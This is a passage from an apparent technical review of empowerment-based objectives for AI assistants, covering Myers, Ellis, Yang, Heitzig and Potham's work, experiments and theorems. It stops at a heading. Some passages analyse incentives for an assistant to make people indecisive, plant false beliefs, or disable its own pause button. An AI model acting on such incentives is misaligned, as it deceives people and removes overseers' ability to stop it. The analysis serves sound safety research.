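$$\pi_H(a\mid s)\propto e^{\beta Q(s,a)}$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is the reward the person can expect after taking action $a$, and $\beta$ sets how reliably they choose the best action. At $\beta=0$ they choose at random. If $J$ is the person's reward averaged over everything they might want, on a scale from 0 to 1, the theorem states that for $\gamma$ close enough to 1,

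$$\sqrt{\mathcal{E}_\gamma}\le\frac{\beta}{e}\,J$$

with $e\approx 2.718$ and empowerment in *nats*, the unit that goes with natural logarithms (1 bit is about 0.69 nats). Rearranging gives a minimum for the person's reward, $J\ge(e/\beta)\sqrt{\mathcal{E}_\gamma}$. With 1 bit of effective empowerment, a person with $\beta=10$ gets an average reward of at least 0.23. For a far more reliable person with $\beta=100$, the guaranteed minimum is only 0.02.

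Boltzmann rationality links the person's actions to their wants. Without some such link, a person's actions could predict the future whether or not they liked that future. Someone who mixes up two medicine bottles every day strongly influences which drug they take, but $\beta$ would have to be negative to describe them. The value $Q$ also uses the real effects of actions and the robot's real policy, so the theorem doesn't cover people who misjudge the controls or don't know what the robot will do.

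The next assumption, which Myers and colleagues call skill coverage, is that every way of dividing a fixed amount of reward among the states is equally likely. This lets the assistant treat all states as equally worth reaching. It is an assumption about goals, though not about any particular person's. Myers and colleagues note that other distributions of reward can work if the objective is corrected to favour the states people are more likely to want, but the designer then needs to know something about what people want.

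The last assumption, ergodicity, is that every state remains reachable. The proof uses it to argue that the direct effect of any single action fades over a long enough period. An action then predicts the distant future only because it reveals what the person wants, and therefore what they will do later.

Suppose there are ten rooms whose doors lock behind anyone who enters. A person with $\beta=1$ chooses a room almost at random, and their choice carries $\ln 10\approx 2.3$ nats of information about where they end up. The theorem doesn't apply, because the person can't leave the room. If it did, it would allow at most $(1/e)^2\approx 0.14$ nats, since $J$ can't exceed 1. Many of the decisions people most want help with, such as selling a house or having an operation, are also hard to reverse.

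Hidden goals also show that effective empowerment isn't purely causal. Someone's plan to go out leads them both to put on a coat and to be outside soon afterwards, but an assistant that can't see the plan counts putting on the coat as influence over being outside.

One step of the proof also seems to be wrong. It limits how much an action can reveal about what the person wants. The result it uses holds for the largest possible difference in value between actions, but the proof puts in an average value, which is usually smaller. Suppose a person with $\beta=1$ wants one of two things, each equally likely, and gets a reward of 1 for the right choice and 0 for the wrong one. They choose correctly 73% of the time, and the choice reveals 0.11 nats about what they want, which is more than the proof's limit of 0.07. The step works if the person almost always gets the full reward, and a weaker version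 of the theorem may well hold, but the published argument doesn't establish the general theorem.

*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) applies the same inequality to language models that act on their own, with $\beta$ describing the model's rationality. According to *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, that work found that effective empowerment correlated highly with success on web tasks. This is useful evidence for the measure, but researchers can run a language model as often as they like to find out what it does, which an assistant can't do with a person.

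### Simulated blocks and kitchens

In 2024, Myers and colleagues tested ESR on a version of Du and colleagues' grid world with 2, 5, 7 or 10 blocks. With two blocks, ESR eventually did about as well as Du and colleagues' method but took longer to learn. With more blocks, ESR did much better than the older method, which did worse than an assistant that acted at random.

They then tried Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen. The simulated person was a *behaviour-cloned* policy, which is a network trained to imitate recorded play. The competing methods were Du and colleagues' method, an assistant that inferred the person's reward from their behaviour, and an assistant that acted at random. These are the average scores in three kitchens:

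| Kitchen | ESR | Reward inference | Du and colleagues' method | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.00 | 60.33 | 36.71 | 59.36 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.40 | 5.96 | 5.69 | 6.02 |
| Cramped Room | 91.33 | 39.24 | 5.13 | 69.26 |

ESR had the highest score in every kitchen, 21% to 40% above the random assistant's. Reward inference was no better than random in two kitchens and barely better in the third, so the table provides little evidence that ESR beats a *good* method of inferring rewards.

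In Coordination Ring, the ESR assistant learned to wait until the simulated person put an onion in a pot, then add one to the same pot, even though another pot was nearly full. Filling the other pot might have been quicker, but following the person's lead makes their choice of pot matter more, which is what the objective rewards.

### Treating predictable code as not worth choosing

In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues apply effective empowerment to programming. The state is the code so far, and the person's action is the next *token*, a word or piece of a word. They ask how much information this token carries about the code that follows. It can't carry more than the uncertainty about the token itself:

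$$I(\ell_{n+1};\ell^+\mid \ell_{1:n})\le H(\ell_{n+1}\mid \ell_{1:n})$$

where $\ell_{1:n}$ is the existing text, $\ell_{n+1}$ the next token and $\ell^+$ the later text. If almost any programmer would type the same thing next, typing it gives the person almost no influence, so the assistant may as well do it for them. The person then gets to the next real decision sooner.

Calculating this uncertainty exactly requires the programmer's policy, which the researchers don't have. They use a language model instead. Their method, called Empower, takes a finished program, cuts it off at a random point, and asks how likely the model considers the text that actually came next. It then selects the longest stretch that satisfies

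$$-\log_2\hat\pi(\ell_{n+1:n+i}\mid \ell_{1:n})<\eta$$

where $\hat\pi$ is the language model's probability for the next $i$ tokens and $\eta$ is a threshold. The assistant learns to write that stretch and then stop.

The language model is the behaviour model, because Ellis and colleagues describe it as an approximation of how likely the human is to take any action in a given state. They didn't show it the programming problem, so it had to predict from the code alone. Although the objective doesn't include a specific goal, the assistant's written instructions included "try to infer what the human wants the next piece of code to be".

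The inequality implies that predictable text can't carry much influence, but it doesn't imply that unpredictable text is important. For example, it's hard to predict whether a programmer will call a variable "total" or "result". The name will appear repeatedly in the later code, so the choice carries information, even though it makes no difference to what the program does.

### Models standing in for programmers

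The training data consisted of 4,138 programming problems, each with one attempted solution written by the language model Gemma. Gemma also played the programmer in the main simulation, where it could accept or reject each suggestion and then add up to ten tokens of its own. In a second simulation, a larger Llama model played the programmer and wrote a new set of training solutions. Each assistant had therefore trained on text by the same model it later helped, an advantage it wouldn't have with a programmer whose work wasn't in its training data.

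The researchers compared Empower with assistants fine-tuned to write a set or random number of tokens and with untrained assistants. These are the percentages of 554 new problems solved, using the best result from each group:

| Simulated programmer | Assistant | Empower | Best fine-tuned alternative | Best untrained alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | Qwen3-8B | 17.8 | 10.1 | 9.2 |
| Gemma | Llama-3.1-8B | 17.6 | 7.0 | 6.4 |
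| Gemma | Qwen3-14B | 17.0 | 10.1 | 8.6 |
| Llama | Qwen3-8B | 21.8 | 16.7 | 19.8 |
| Llama | Llama-3.1-8B | 28.2 | 11.2 | 17.0 |
| Llama | Qwen3-14B | 24.9 | 16.5 | 17.4 |

Empower scored higher in every comparison, although its lead over the untrained Qwen3-8B with the Llama programmer is within the margin of error. The 2025 abstract of *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* reports an average gain of 192% over fine-tuning. That figure matches only one combination, in which Llama was both assistant and programmer and the fine-tuned baseline always wrote 20 tokens. With Gemma as the programmer, the gains over fine-tuning to 10 or 20 tokens ranged from 68% to 184%. The abstract of the 2026 conference version no longer includes the 192% figure.

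### Eighteen real programmers

The study with real people is more informative about whether a general behaviour model is good enough. Each participant worked alone on one of two Python problems for up to 25 minutes, then worked on it for 15 minutes with each of two assistants, Empower and an untrained version of the same Llama model, in random order.

Of the 18 people, 14 (78%) preferred Empower. The reported p-value of 0.015 is for a one-sided test, which checks only for a preference in the expected direction. A two-sided test gives about 0.03. Only 61% found Empower's suggestions more relevant, which could easily be chance (p = 0.24).

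At the reported rates, each participant accepted roughly 17 suggestions from Empower and 21 from the other assistant. Empower's acceptance rate was 31% higher, but it made only about 208 suggestions per person, compared with about 333 from the other assistant. People seem to have liked Empower largely because it interrupted them less. The study didn't include another fine-tuned assistant for comparison, so it can't separate the effect of the empowerment rule from the effect of training on short pieces of suitable code. It also doesn't report whether participants solved more problems.

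The threshold was much looser in this study than in the simulations. The simulations used $\eta=0.32$, which requires the whole stretch to have a probability of at least 80%. The study used $\eta=4$, which requires a probability of only 1 in 16. A stretch of twenty tokens would pass if each were 88% likely. A summary of the 2026 version for general readers describes the training text as what the assistant "is confident every human would write". That description fits the simulations better than the study. Participants in a pilot preferred the looser setting, so users may not prefer the setting the theory recommends.

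### Predictable choices that matter

Suppose a nurse fills in a form that asks about allergies, and 95% of patients have none. "None" is then predictable enough for the assistant to write it even under the strict threshold. The assistant can't recognise the other 5% from the text so far, so it will tend to suggest "none" for them too, even though their answer may be the most important word on the form.

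Information measures how uncertain a choice is, regardless of what depends on it. The nurse's choice between "none" and anything else carries at most 0.29 bits, whether a mistake would cause a rash or kill the patient. A designer could tell the assistant never to complete certain fields, and for allergies this would be easy. But choosing those fields requires knowledge of what matters to people, which the empowerment objective doesn't contain.

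The coding assistant's safeguard is that nothing enters the program until the programmer accepts it. Participants in the study rejected more than nine in ten suggestions, so they were not accepting everything out of habit. The safeguard is weaker when suggestions are nearly always right, since people have less reason to check them. It would disappear in one application that Ellis and colleagues propose, in which an assistant works out when a person would predictably take an action and takes it for them. Such an assistant might renew a subscription that someone has renewed every year but would have cancelled this time.

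A general model of behaviour can also be wrong about an unusual person. The training rule uses the predictions of a language model, which mostly predicts what is common. A programmer who has good reasons for an uncommon design will get more suggestions that lead away from it. The programmer can reject all of these suggestions, but will get less help than someone using a common design.

### People who stay the same

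An assistant that measures influence under someone's real behaviour also has to account for changes in that behaviour, including changes it causes. In the theorem by Myers and colleagues, the person responds to whatever policy the robot adopts, but the behaviour-cloned cook in their experiments learned from recordings and didn't keep learning while the assistant trained.

Yang and colleagues make the same simplification in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, which studies how helping one person can reduce a bystander's influence. Their simulated user and bystander plan routes with A\*, a standard method. They can reroute around a box, but they never learn from what the assistant does. Because their policies are fixed, any change in the bystander's influence comes from the assistant. When the assistant could move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps, it disempowered the bystander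 in 27% of the generated layouts if it maximised the user's empowerment, compared with 96% if it inferred the user's goal.

These figures measure how much a person's first move affects where they are three steps later if everyone moves randomly. The paper defines effective empowerment using the real policies of the user and the bystander, but the program that estimates it draws everyone's actions uniformly at random. Calculating it as defined would hardly have worked, because the paper's state includes the goals. Given the goals, a route planner's next move is almost completely predictable, so its effective empowerment is close to zero wherever it stands.

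Yang and colleagues write that real people may adapt if an assistant repeatedly disempowers them. In one of their simulations, the assistant stays on the bystander's goal, and the bystander keeps trying to reach it. A real person might complain, push the assistant away or give up. Someone who gave up would become more predictable and so lose effective empowerment, but an estimate based on random moves would stay the same.

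If people adapt, an assistant can also raise its score by changing how they choose. An assistant trained with a fixed human policy can learn to put someone in situations where they choose less predictably, as when the café stops serving tea, but it can't learn to change how they choose in the same situation, because nothing it does during training has that effect. An assistant that kept learning alongside real people could learn to do both, and might raise its score more easily by making the tea drinker indecisive than by improving the menu.

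## Putting a model of human behaviour into the objective

Capacity does not depend on how a person chooses, but effective empowerment depends on how they currently choose. Maximising effective empowerment can therefore give an assistant a reason to take tea off the menu. Heitzig and Potham instead score a situation by how well a person could pursue each of many possible goals, and they state explicitly how the person would act with each goal. They first proposed this in 2025, in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, and derived a revised version from a list of axioms in 2026.

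### Adding up the goals a person could reach

A goal here is a set of states in which the person has what they want, such as all the states in which they are in the library. A *goal-conditioned policy* gives the probability of each action in each state if the person had a given goal. The assistant combines this policy with its own policy and a model of how the world responds. The result is the person's *goal-attainment capability* for goal $g$ in state $s$:

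$$C_g(s)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } g \text{ is met in } s\\ 0 & \text{if everything ends in } s \text{ with } g \text{ unmet}\\ \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[C_g(s')\right] & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here $s'$ is the next state, and the discount factor $\gamma$ is slightly below 1. Capability is therefore the probability that the person reaches the goal, reduced a little for each step they need. If $\gamma=0.99$, a goal that someone is certain to reach in three steps has a capability of 0.97.

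*Individual power* combines the capabilities for all the possible goals:

$$I(s)=\log_2\sum_g C_g(s)^{\zeta}$$

The exponent $\zeta$ (zeta) sets the weight on reliability and must be greater than 1. With $\zeta=2$, two goals the person is sure to reach add 2 to the sum, while four goals they reach half the time add only 1. Heitzig and Potham prefer $\zeta=2$ partly because it makes the scale symmetrical. Someone who can bring about any of $k$ outcomes has $\log_2 k$ bits, and someone for whom chance picks one of the $k$ has $-\log_2 k$ bits. Setting $\zeta=2$ is a convention, not a finding about people, and it affects some of the results below.

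If people never make mistakes and their actions have reliable effects, individual power equals capacity, apart from the discount. The panel with four buttons and four lamps still scores 2 bits. The two measures differ when people err. An assistant that maximised capacity had a reason not to teach the person who always presses the wrong one of two buttons. An assistant that maximised individual power would give them a lesson that cut their error rate to 30%, because it would raise their capability for each lamp from 0 to 0.7.

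Individual power also avoids the strange result in the café. If the tea drinker could order any drink correctly, they have 3 bits with eight drinks and 2.81 bits with seven, however predictable their order is. But the measure gives tea no more weight than the seven drinks this customer never orders, so removing tea reduces individual power no more than removing one of those. The measure also doesn't penalise persuasion. If an assistant talked a client into wanting only one savings fund, the client's individual power would stay the same, because the calculation never uses the client's actual goal.

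### Habits, limited rationality and beliefs about other people

The formulas above work with any goal-conditioned policy. In an appendix, Heitzig and Potham describe an example that mixes habit with imperfect deliberation. Written out, it is

$$\pi(a\mid s,g)=\nu\,\pi^0(a\mid s,g)+(1-\nu)\,\frac{e^{\beta Q(s,g,a)}}{\sum_{a'}e^{\beta Q(s,g,a')}}$$

With probability $\nu$, the person follows their usual behaviour, $\pi^0$. Otherwise they are Boltzmann-rational with parameter $\beta$. $Q$ is how good the person expects an action to be for reaching the goal. It depends on what they believe other people will do, and these beliefs may be wrong.

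The model represents social norms through people's habits and their beliefs about others. A driver who expects everyone else to keep right will keep right too, which gives the assistant a reason to do the same, because a collision would reduce the driver's power. The 2025 paper describes the habits, their weight $\nu$ and the beliefs about others as the only parts of the assistant's world model that depend heavily on meaning; the rest specifies which states lead to which.

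A model of habits can settle questions that capacity can't, but only if it also predicts what happens when a habit is interrupted. Suppose the woman who walks to work along the canal path acts from habit 80% of the time, each route counts as a possible goal, and $\beta=4$. With four routes, her individual power is 0.12 bits, because she usually takes the canal path whichever route she wants. The city then closes that path and opens five others. If her habit lapses and she deliberates about all eight routes, her power rises to 2.65 bits. If she is lost without the habit and picks a route at random 80% of the time, it falls to −0.70 bits. The assistant would support the change in the first case and oppose it in the second, but her past walks don't show which case applies to her.

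Heitzig and Potham also allow $\beta$ to vary between situations. This gives the assistant a reason to prefer situations in which people think more clearly, so it might, for example, leave a tired user's decision until the morning. They suggest estimating $\beta$ from observations and cite work that classifies mental workload from brain recordings.

### Capacity as the score of a fully rational person

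Proposition 3 in the 2026 paper compares individual power with capacity for someone who makes a single choice. Each outcome is a separate goal, and the person always picks the action most likely to produce the outcome they want. With $\zeta=1$, individual power is at least as high as capacity. For example, if faulty wiring makes each of two buttons light the wrong lamp 10% of the time, individual power is $\log_2(0.9+0.9)\approx 0.85$ bits and capacity is 0.53 bits. For larger $\zeta$, individual power is at least as high as a version of capacity that subtracts a penalty for unpredictable outcomes.

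The inequality can fail when the person makes mistakes. Six options with reliable effects have a capacity of 2.58 bits. But a Boltzmann-rational person with $\beta=2$ picks the option they want only 60% of the time, so their individual power is 1.84 bits even with $\zeta=1$. Heitzig and Potham conclude that capacity "in a sense" corresponds to fully rational actors.

The qualification is needed because capacity contains no goals, so it can't require anyone to pursue them well. Even a person who always presses the wrong button has a full bit of capacity. The proposition does show, more narrowly, that an assistant that treats capacity as a measure of how well people can get what they want will assume an imperfect chooser has an ability that only a perfect chooser is sure to have. The proof covers single choices, and Heitzig and Potham conjecture that the result extends to longer sequences.

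### How many options to offer

Their clearest result concerns the size of a menu. Suppose an assistant can offer any number $k$ of options, each of which meets a different goal. A Boltzmann-rational person picks the option they want with probability $e^\beta/(e^\beta+k-1)$, so their individual power is

$$I(k)=\log_2 k+\zeta\log_2\frac{e^\beta}{e^\beta+k-1}$$

The first term grows as the menu gets longer, and the second falls because the person makes more mistakes. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best number of options:

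$$k^*\approx\frac{e^\beta-1}{\zeta-1}$$

These are the values for $\zeta=2$:

| Options | Right choice if β = 2 | Individual power if β = 2 | Individual power if β = 4 | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| 2 | 88% | 0.63 bits | 0.95 bits | 1 bit |
| 6 | 60% | 1.09 bits | 2.33 bits | 2.58 bits |
| 16 | 33% | 0.80 bits | 3.30 bits | 4 bits |
| 54 | 12% | −0.31 bits | 3.80 bits | 5.75 bits |
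| 64 | 10% | −0.50 bits | 3.79 bits | 6 bits |

For a person with $\beta=2$, the assistant would offer six options. Offering 64 instead adds more than 3 bits of capacity but reduces the person's individual power by more than 1.5 bits. The negative numbers arise because the example leaves out goals that the person has already met. Including the present state as a goal would keep the total at or above zero without changing the best menu.

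Heitzig and Potham say that such an assistant avoids overwhelming people. But with $\zeta=2$, it adds options until the person picks the right one only slightly more than half the time. In general, the success rate at the best menu is roughly $1-1/\zeta$. For someone with $\beta=4$, $\zeta$ would have to be about 10 for the assistant to choose a menu small enough that they pick correctly nine times out of ten. With $\zeta=1$, the menu would have no maximum length, because every extra option would increase individual power a little. The length of the menu therefore depends on a judgement about how much reliability matters, as well as on how people choose.

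The paper contrasts this assistant with one that maximises capacity, which it says would offer as many options as possible. That claim holds if the channel's input is the option the person clicks. If the input is the option they meant to click, their mistakes count as noise, as slips did in the two-button example. For $\beta=2$, capacity then peaks at 0.68 bits with five options and falls to 0.17 bits with 64 options. So a capacity calculation can also favour a short menu, but only if someone includes the person's errors in the channel.

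The model of the menu is also very simple. Every wrong option is equally tempting, and it makes no difference whether the list is alphabetical or has a search box. But some kinds of organisation do help. If the assistant sorts the 64 options into eight groups of eight, and the person picks a group and then an option, the same formula for choice gives 0.46 bits instead of −0.50. The modelled person is quite careless about the group because they expect to make a mistake at the next step anyway. People who know exactly which group they need probably don't behave like that.

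### Asking for confirmation

Heitzig and Potham also work out how often an assistant should check an order. The person wants it to do A or B, but gives the wrong answer with probability $\varepsilon$ each time. The assistant commits itself to acting only after $k$ orders that agree. If they don't agree, the person starts again. Capability for either goal is then

$$C(k)=\frac{\gamma^k(1-\varepsilon)^k}{1-\gamma^k\left[1-(1-\varepsilon)^k-\varepsilon^k\right]}$$

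The numerator is the discounted chance of giving the right order $k$ times in a row, and the denominator accounts for rounds that end in disagreement. With an error rate of 10% and a discount factor of 0.99, capability is 0.891 if the assistant acts on the first order, 0.964 if it waits for two, and 0.958 if it waits for three. The assistant therefore asks for the order once more before acting.

More mistakes don't always justify asking more often. By the same formula, the assistant would act at once if the person's error rate were 1%, wait for three orders at 30%, and act at once again at 49%. Someone who answers almost at random needs so many rounds to give consistent answers that the delay outweighs the benefit of checking.

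The answer also depends on whether the first round is discounted. The 2025 paper analyses the same exchange with the same numbers but doesn't discount that round, and finds that the assistant should wait for three orders. This matters little in practice, since waiting for two orders or three makes a difference of less than 0.01 in either version.

A more serious assumption is that mistakes are independent, so a second is no more likely after a first. This is reasonable for slips of the finger, but not for someone who has misunderstood what A does and will confirm the wrong order every time, or for someone who clicks "yes" out of habit. Asking either of them a second question leaves the success rate at 90% and adds a delay, so capability falls from 0.891 to 0.882. An assistant with an accurate model of such a person wouldn't ask the second question, but one that assumed independent slips would.

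According to Heitzig and Potham, an assistant that maximised capacity would have no reason to ask for confirmation, because it wouldn't consider human mistakes. As with the menu, this depends on where the channel starts. If it starts at the order the person meant to give, a second question raises capacity from 0.53 to 0.90 bits, ignoring the delay.

### Promises, labels and false beliefs

An assistant that models beliefs also has a reason to announce what it will do. In an example in the 2025 paper, an assistant can do task A or task B, and the person has to press one of two buttons. If the assistant promises to do A for button one and B for button two, a person with $\beta=2$ gets the task they want 88% of the time, and their individual power is 0.63 bits. If the assistant makes the same plan but keeps it secret, the person has to guess, so each task has a capability of 1/2 and individual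 power is −1 bit. That is worse than the 0 bits the person would have if the assistant did A without asking.

The 2026 paper proves a more general version for one perfectly rational person. The assistant can commit to any plan at the start, and the person considers every action possible unless the assistant has ruled it out. The assistant then does at least as well by committing to the plan it would have followed anyway. The commitment only makes the person's expectations correct, and someone who plans perfectly can't do worse with correct expectations. The proof doesn't cover people who plan badly, and Heitzig and Potham note that a complicated plan would be impossible to communicate in full.

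This removes one of the problems with capacity. An assistant that used capacity had no reason to put up a sign for the first-time visitor who didn't know which side of the entrance the library was on. Individual power takes into account that the visitor is guessing, so the sign is worth 2 bits to a visitor who will follow it.

The 2025 paper creates this incentive by assuming that people expect the worst action the assistant hasn't ruled out. It acknowledges that it makes this assumption so that the assistant gains something by making promises, not because the assumption is realistic. But the same assumption is also used to estimate what people will do, and the model that creates the best incentives won't always give the best forecast. For example, someone who has used an unlabelled button for a year knows what it does, but the assistant would still expect them to press buttons at random.

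When the objective includes a model of people's beliefs, the assistant can also gain by deceiving them. The 2025 paper describes two people who can each cooperate or defect. If they predict each other correctly, one cooperates and one defects, and they reach their goals with probabilities of 1/3 and 1. If each wrongly expects the other to defect, both cooperate, and each succeeds with a probability of 3/4. The assistant's overall score gives extra weight to whoever has less power, so the second outcome scores higher and the assistant has a reason to create the false beliefs. Heitzig and Potham suggest penalising any gap between what people believe about each other and what the assistant predicts.

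### When the assistant misjudges how well people choose

The best number of options to offer grows exponentially with $\beta$, so a small mistake about the person's $\beta$ has a large effect. If an assistant believes that $\beta=4$ when it is really 2, it will offer about 54 options and expect the person to have 3.80 bits of individual power. The person will find what they want in only about one attempt in eight, and will have −0.31 bits. Six options would have given them 1.09 bits.

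The opposite mistake loses about as many bits. An assistant that offers six options to someone with $\beta=4$ leaves them with 2.33 bits instead of 3.80. If what they want is among the six, they get it 92% of the time, but the assistant has left out 48 of the 54 options they could have had.

The 2025 paper suggests a plausible range for $\beta$ of about 3 to 7, assuming that people typically err between 0.1% and 5% of the time. With $\zeta=2$, the ends of that range correspond to menus of 19 and 999 options.

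The paper's remedy is to start with a probability for each value of $\beta$ and average the person's capability over those values. This has limited benefit because the average favours more capable people, who have more bits to gain. If the assistant assigns equal probability to $\beta=2$ and $\beta=4$, it maximises the average by offering about 36 options. A person with $\beta=4$ then has 3.74 bits, close to their best, while one with $\beta=2$ has 0.13 bits.

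Confirmation is much less sensitive to the assumed error rate. An assistant that assumed a 1% error rate when the real rate was 10% would act on the first order without confirming it, and capability would be 0.891 instead of 0.964. The effect is smaller because an extra question changes the result only slightly either way, whereas a menu can grow without limit.

For some decisions, a forecast of what people will do matters more than an estimate of how well they choose. Heitzig and Potham analyse an assistant that can disable its own pause button. In their numerical example, the person has a power of 100 with the assistant running and 90 without it. The assistant leaves the button working only if it expects the person to press it in fewer than about one step in eleven. If it overestimated how often the person would pause it, it could disable a button that the person would have used sensibly.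 The same applies to dangerous options, such as a pill in the 2025 paper that causes a permanent coma. The assistant hands over the pill only if it thinks the person is extremely unlikely to take it. For the values in the example, the threshold is below one in a million per step.

### The same table that goal inference uses

An assistant that infers goals updates its probability for each one by Bayes' rule:

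$$P(g\mid s,a)\propto P(g)\,\pi(a\mid s,g)$$

The second factor, the likelihood, is the probability that the person would take the action if they had that goal, which is the goal-conditioned policy again. Heitzig and Potham's assistant uses the same table of probabilities to work out how well the person would do with each goal.

In the menu with six options and $\beta=2$, a person who wants tea picks it with a probability of 0.60, which is their capability for getting tea. If the person picks tea and the assistant considered all six goals equally likely beforehand, the probability that they wanted tea is also 0.60. If the assistant wrongly believed that $\beta=4$, it would compute 0.92 in both cases, making it overconfident about the person's wishes when inferring goals and about their abilities when measuring power.

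Heitzig and Potham therefore leave out the belief about which goal the person holds, but keep the model of how goals lead to actions. Du and colleagues saw two problems with goal inference. The person's true goal may be missing from the list of possible goals, and people may not act as the model predicts. A goal set that covers every possible state largely deals with the first problem, but not the second.

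An assistant that measures power and overestimates the person's rationality offers too many options or asks too few questions, but it never commits to a single goal. That is probably safer than pursuing the wrong goal, at least when the person can ignore the options the assistant has added.

Learning the table isn't easy either. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that observing behaviour alone isn't enough to separate what someone wants from how they pursue it, and a goal-conditioned policy describes how people pursue what they want. Researchers can avoid this problem by giving volunteers a goal and watching what they do, as Reddy and colleagues did when they recorded players with known landing sites. An assistant for everyday life would need data in which the goals are known, or an assumption that takes their place.

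The assistant also has some beliefs about goals. To forecast what will happen next, it has to predict what people will do, which it does by averaging their behaviour over all the goals they might have. In the 2025 paper, the forecast draws each person's goal afresh at every step. It therefore treats someone who has walked towards the library for ten minutes as just as likely as before to turn round and head for the café. Being goal-agnostic here means having a fixed distribution over goals.

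Heitzig and Potham acknowledge how close the two approaches are. In an assistance game, a standard framework for helpful machines, the assistant starts out uncertain about what the person wants and learns it as they interact. One could get a mixture of the two, they write, by replacing the plain sum over goals with an average that gives more weight to the likelier ones:

$$I_P(s)=\log_2\sum_g P(g)\,C_g(s)^{\zeta}$$

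If $P$ never changes and weights all goals equally, this is individual power minus a constant. If $P$ changes quickly with each new observation, the assistant behaves more like one that infers goals. The behaviour model is the same in both cases.

### Wishful thinking and predictions that change people

Heitzig and Potham warn that the training process could produce "convenient" but inaccurate models of the world, and so lead to "wishful thinking", particularly about human behaviour. In the menu example, an assistant that correctly believes that $\beta=2$ can score at most 1.09 bits. If its belief drifts to $\beta=4$, it can offer 54 options and record 3.80 bits, although it has made the person worse off. Training that rewarded high scores without checking the model against real behaviour would favour this drift.

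They also warn about *performative* predictions, which change what they predict. Suppose an assistant expects a program's advanced commands to confuse a user, so it hides them. The user never learns the commands, and the expectation turns out to be right. If the assistant had left them visible, the user might have mastered them within a week. Heitzig and Potham think it might help to ask the model what people would do in situations the prediction hasn't influenced, but they don't develop this.

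The person's own expectations can create a similar circle. An appendix to the 2025 paper describes someone who earns a reward of 1 each time they choose the better of two actions, but loses all future rewards the first time they choose the worse one. The value of the better action depends on whether they expect to keep choosing well, which in turn depends on that value. With $\beta=0.2$ and a discount factor of 0.99, the paper's equations have three solutions, in which the person chooses well about 63% of the time, about 93% of the time, or practically always. (The paper prints different percentages, which don't seem to fit the set-up it describes, but it also finds three solutions.) So knowing $\beta$ exactly may not be enough to predict how someone will behave. The 2026 paper avoids the problem by assuming a world in which no state can recur.

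Heitzig and Potham offer several safeguards. The first is soft maximisation, in which the assistant favours actions with higher scores without always taking the best one:

$$\pi_r(a)\propto 2^{\beta_r Q_r(a)}$$

Here $Q_r(a)$ is the long-term score, in bits, that the assistant expects from action $a$, and $\beta_r$ sets how strongly it prefers higher scores. This rule limits the damage when several actions have nearly equal scores, but it doesn't correct a biased model. If $\beta_r=5$, only the person's present power counts, and the remaining weights in the objective are 1, an assistant that wrongly believes $\beta=4$ is about 160 times as likely to offer 54 options as to offer six.

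The other two safeguards concern goals. Heitzig and Potham expect that designers could take the set of possible goals from language models, which would require statistics about people in general but no data about a particular person's goals. They also make the set wide enough to cover every state, so the assistant doesn't depend on having guessed the right few goals. Both steps reduce the risk of a mistaken goal model but do little about a mistaken $\beta$. An error in $\beta$ raises or lowers the capabilities for all goals together, so adding more goals doesn't average it out. Population data is also weaker for estimating $\beta$, because the average person's reliability may be a poor guide to that of someone with dementia.

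With a wide goal set, the assistant's priorities depend on how many goals of each kind the set lists, a problem Heitzig and Potham recognise in their 2026 paper. If the set lists forty kinds of coffee and one kind of tea, the assistant will give far higher priority to keeping the coffee machine running than to keeping tea available. They suggest making every possible state a goal so that nobody has to draw up a list, but someone still has to decide how finely to divide the world into states.

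### The one simulation

Most of these results are calculations about small invented situations. The only experiment in either paper is a simulation in the 2025 paper. A simulated person in a small grid world wants to reach a square behind a locked door, which they can't open. The robot isn't given this goal and treats every open square as a possible goal. In all five training runs, which differed only in their random numbers, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way.

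This shows that a robot can learn to maximise the measure, at least in a tiny world, and can produce a useful sequence of steps without knowing the person's goal. It doesn't test the behaviour model, because the robot's model of the person was correct by construction. The researchers first trained the simulated person to pursue each possible goal and then froze the resulting policies. The robot trained with a person who followed those policies, and it used the same policies to calculate that person's power.

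The published settings include a rate at which the simulated person tries random actions, but no weight for habits. They also include no values for beliefs about other people, because the simulation had only one person. The paper doesn't compare the robot with one that maximised capacity. Such a robot would probably have opened the door too, because doing so lets the person reach more squares. A menu, a confirmation question or an unlabelled button would have distinguished the two measures better, but the papers analyse those cases only in theory.

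In 2026, Heitzig and Potham promised a companion paper on estimating the measures in larger worlds and testing the approach empirically, but it doesn't appear to have come out yet. Heitzig's later paper with Ruiz-Serra and colleagues orders empowerment and individual power in a chain of inequalities. It is also theoretical and takes a goal-conditioned human policy as given.

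## What influence guarantees about getting what one wants

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues connect empowerment with Heitzig and Potham's individual power through *goal revelation*, which is how much an observer could learn about a person's goal by watching what happens. They treat the goal $G$ as one of $N$ equally likely possibilities and write $\xi$ for the *trajectory*, the sequence of states that follows. Goal revelation is then

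$$I(G;\xi)=H(G)-H(G\mid\xi)$$

It is zero if the trajectory provides no clue to the goal, and $\log_2 N$ bits if it always gives the goal away. The main result puts four quantities in order:

$$B\;\le\; I(G;\xi)\;\le\; I(A\to\xi)\;\le\;\mathfrak{E}$$

$B$ is a lower bound calculated from individual power. $I(A\to\xi)$ is the directed information from the person's actions to the trajectory under their actual behaviour, and is closely related to effective empowerment. $\mathfrak{E}$ is closed-loop empowerment, where the person can react along the way.

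Each of the four has a different value in the following invented example. A panel has five buttons, and each lights its own lamp. A person wants one of the first four lamps and presses once. They press the right button 90% of the time and otherwise press one of the other three among the first four. They never press the fifth button.

| Quantity | Question it answers | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Floor from individual power (ζ = 2) | How well could the person reach each possible goal? | 1.00 bits |
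| Goal revelation | How much does the outcome show about which goal they had? | 1.37 bits |
| Influence of real behaviour | How much do their actual presses affect the outcome? | 2.00 bits |
| Empowerment | How much could presses affect the outcome? | 2.32 bits |

Slips account for the gap between 1.37 and 2.00 bits, because a slip affects which lamp lights but is unrelated to the goal. The fifth lamp accounts for the gap between 2.00 and 2.32 bits. The floor is below revelation here only because of the exponent $\zeta$. With $\zeta=1$, the floor would also be 1.37 bits.

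### Why the order holds

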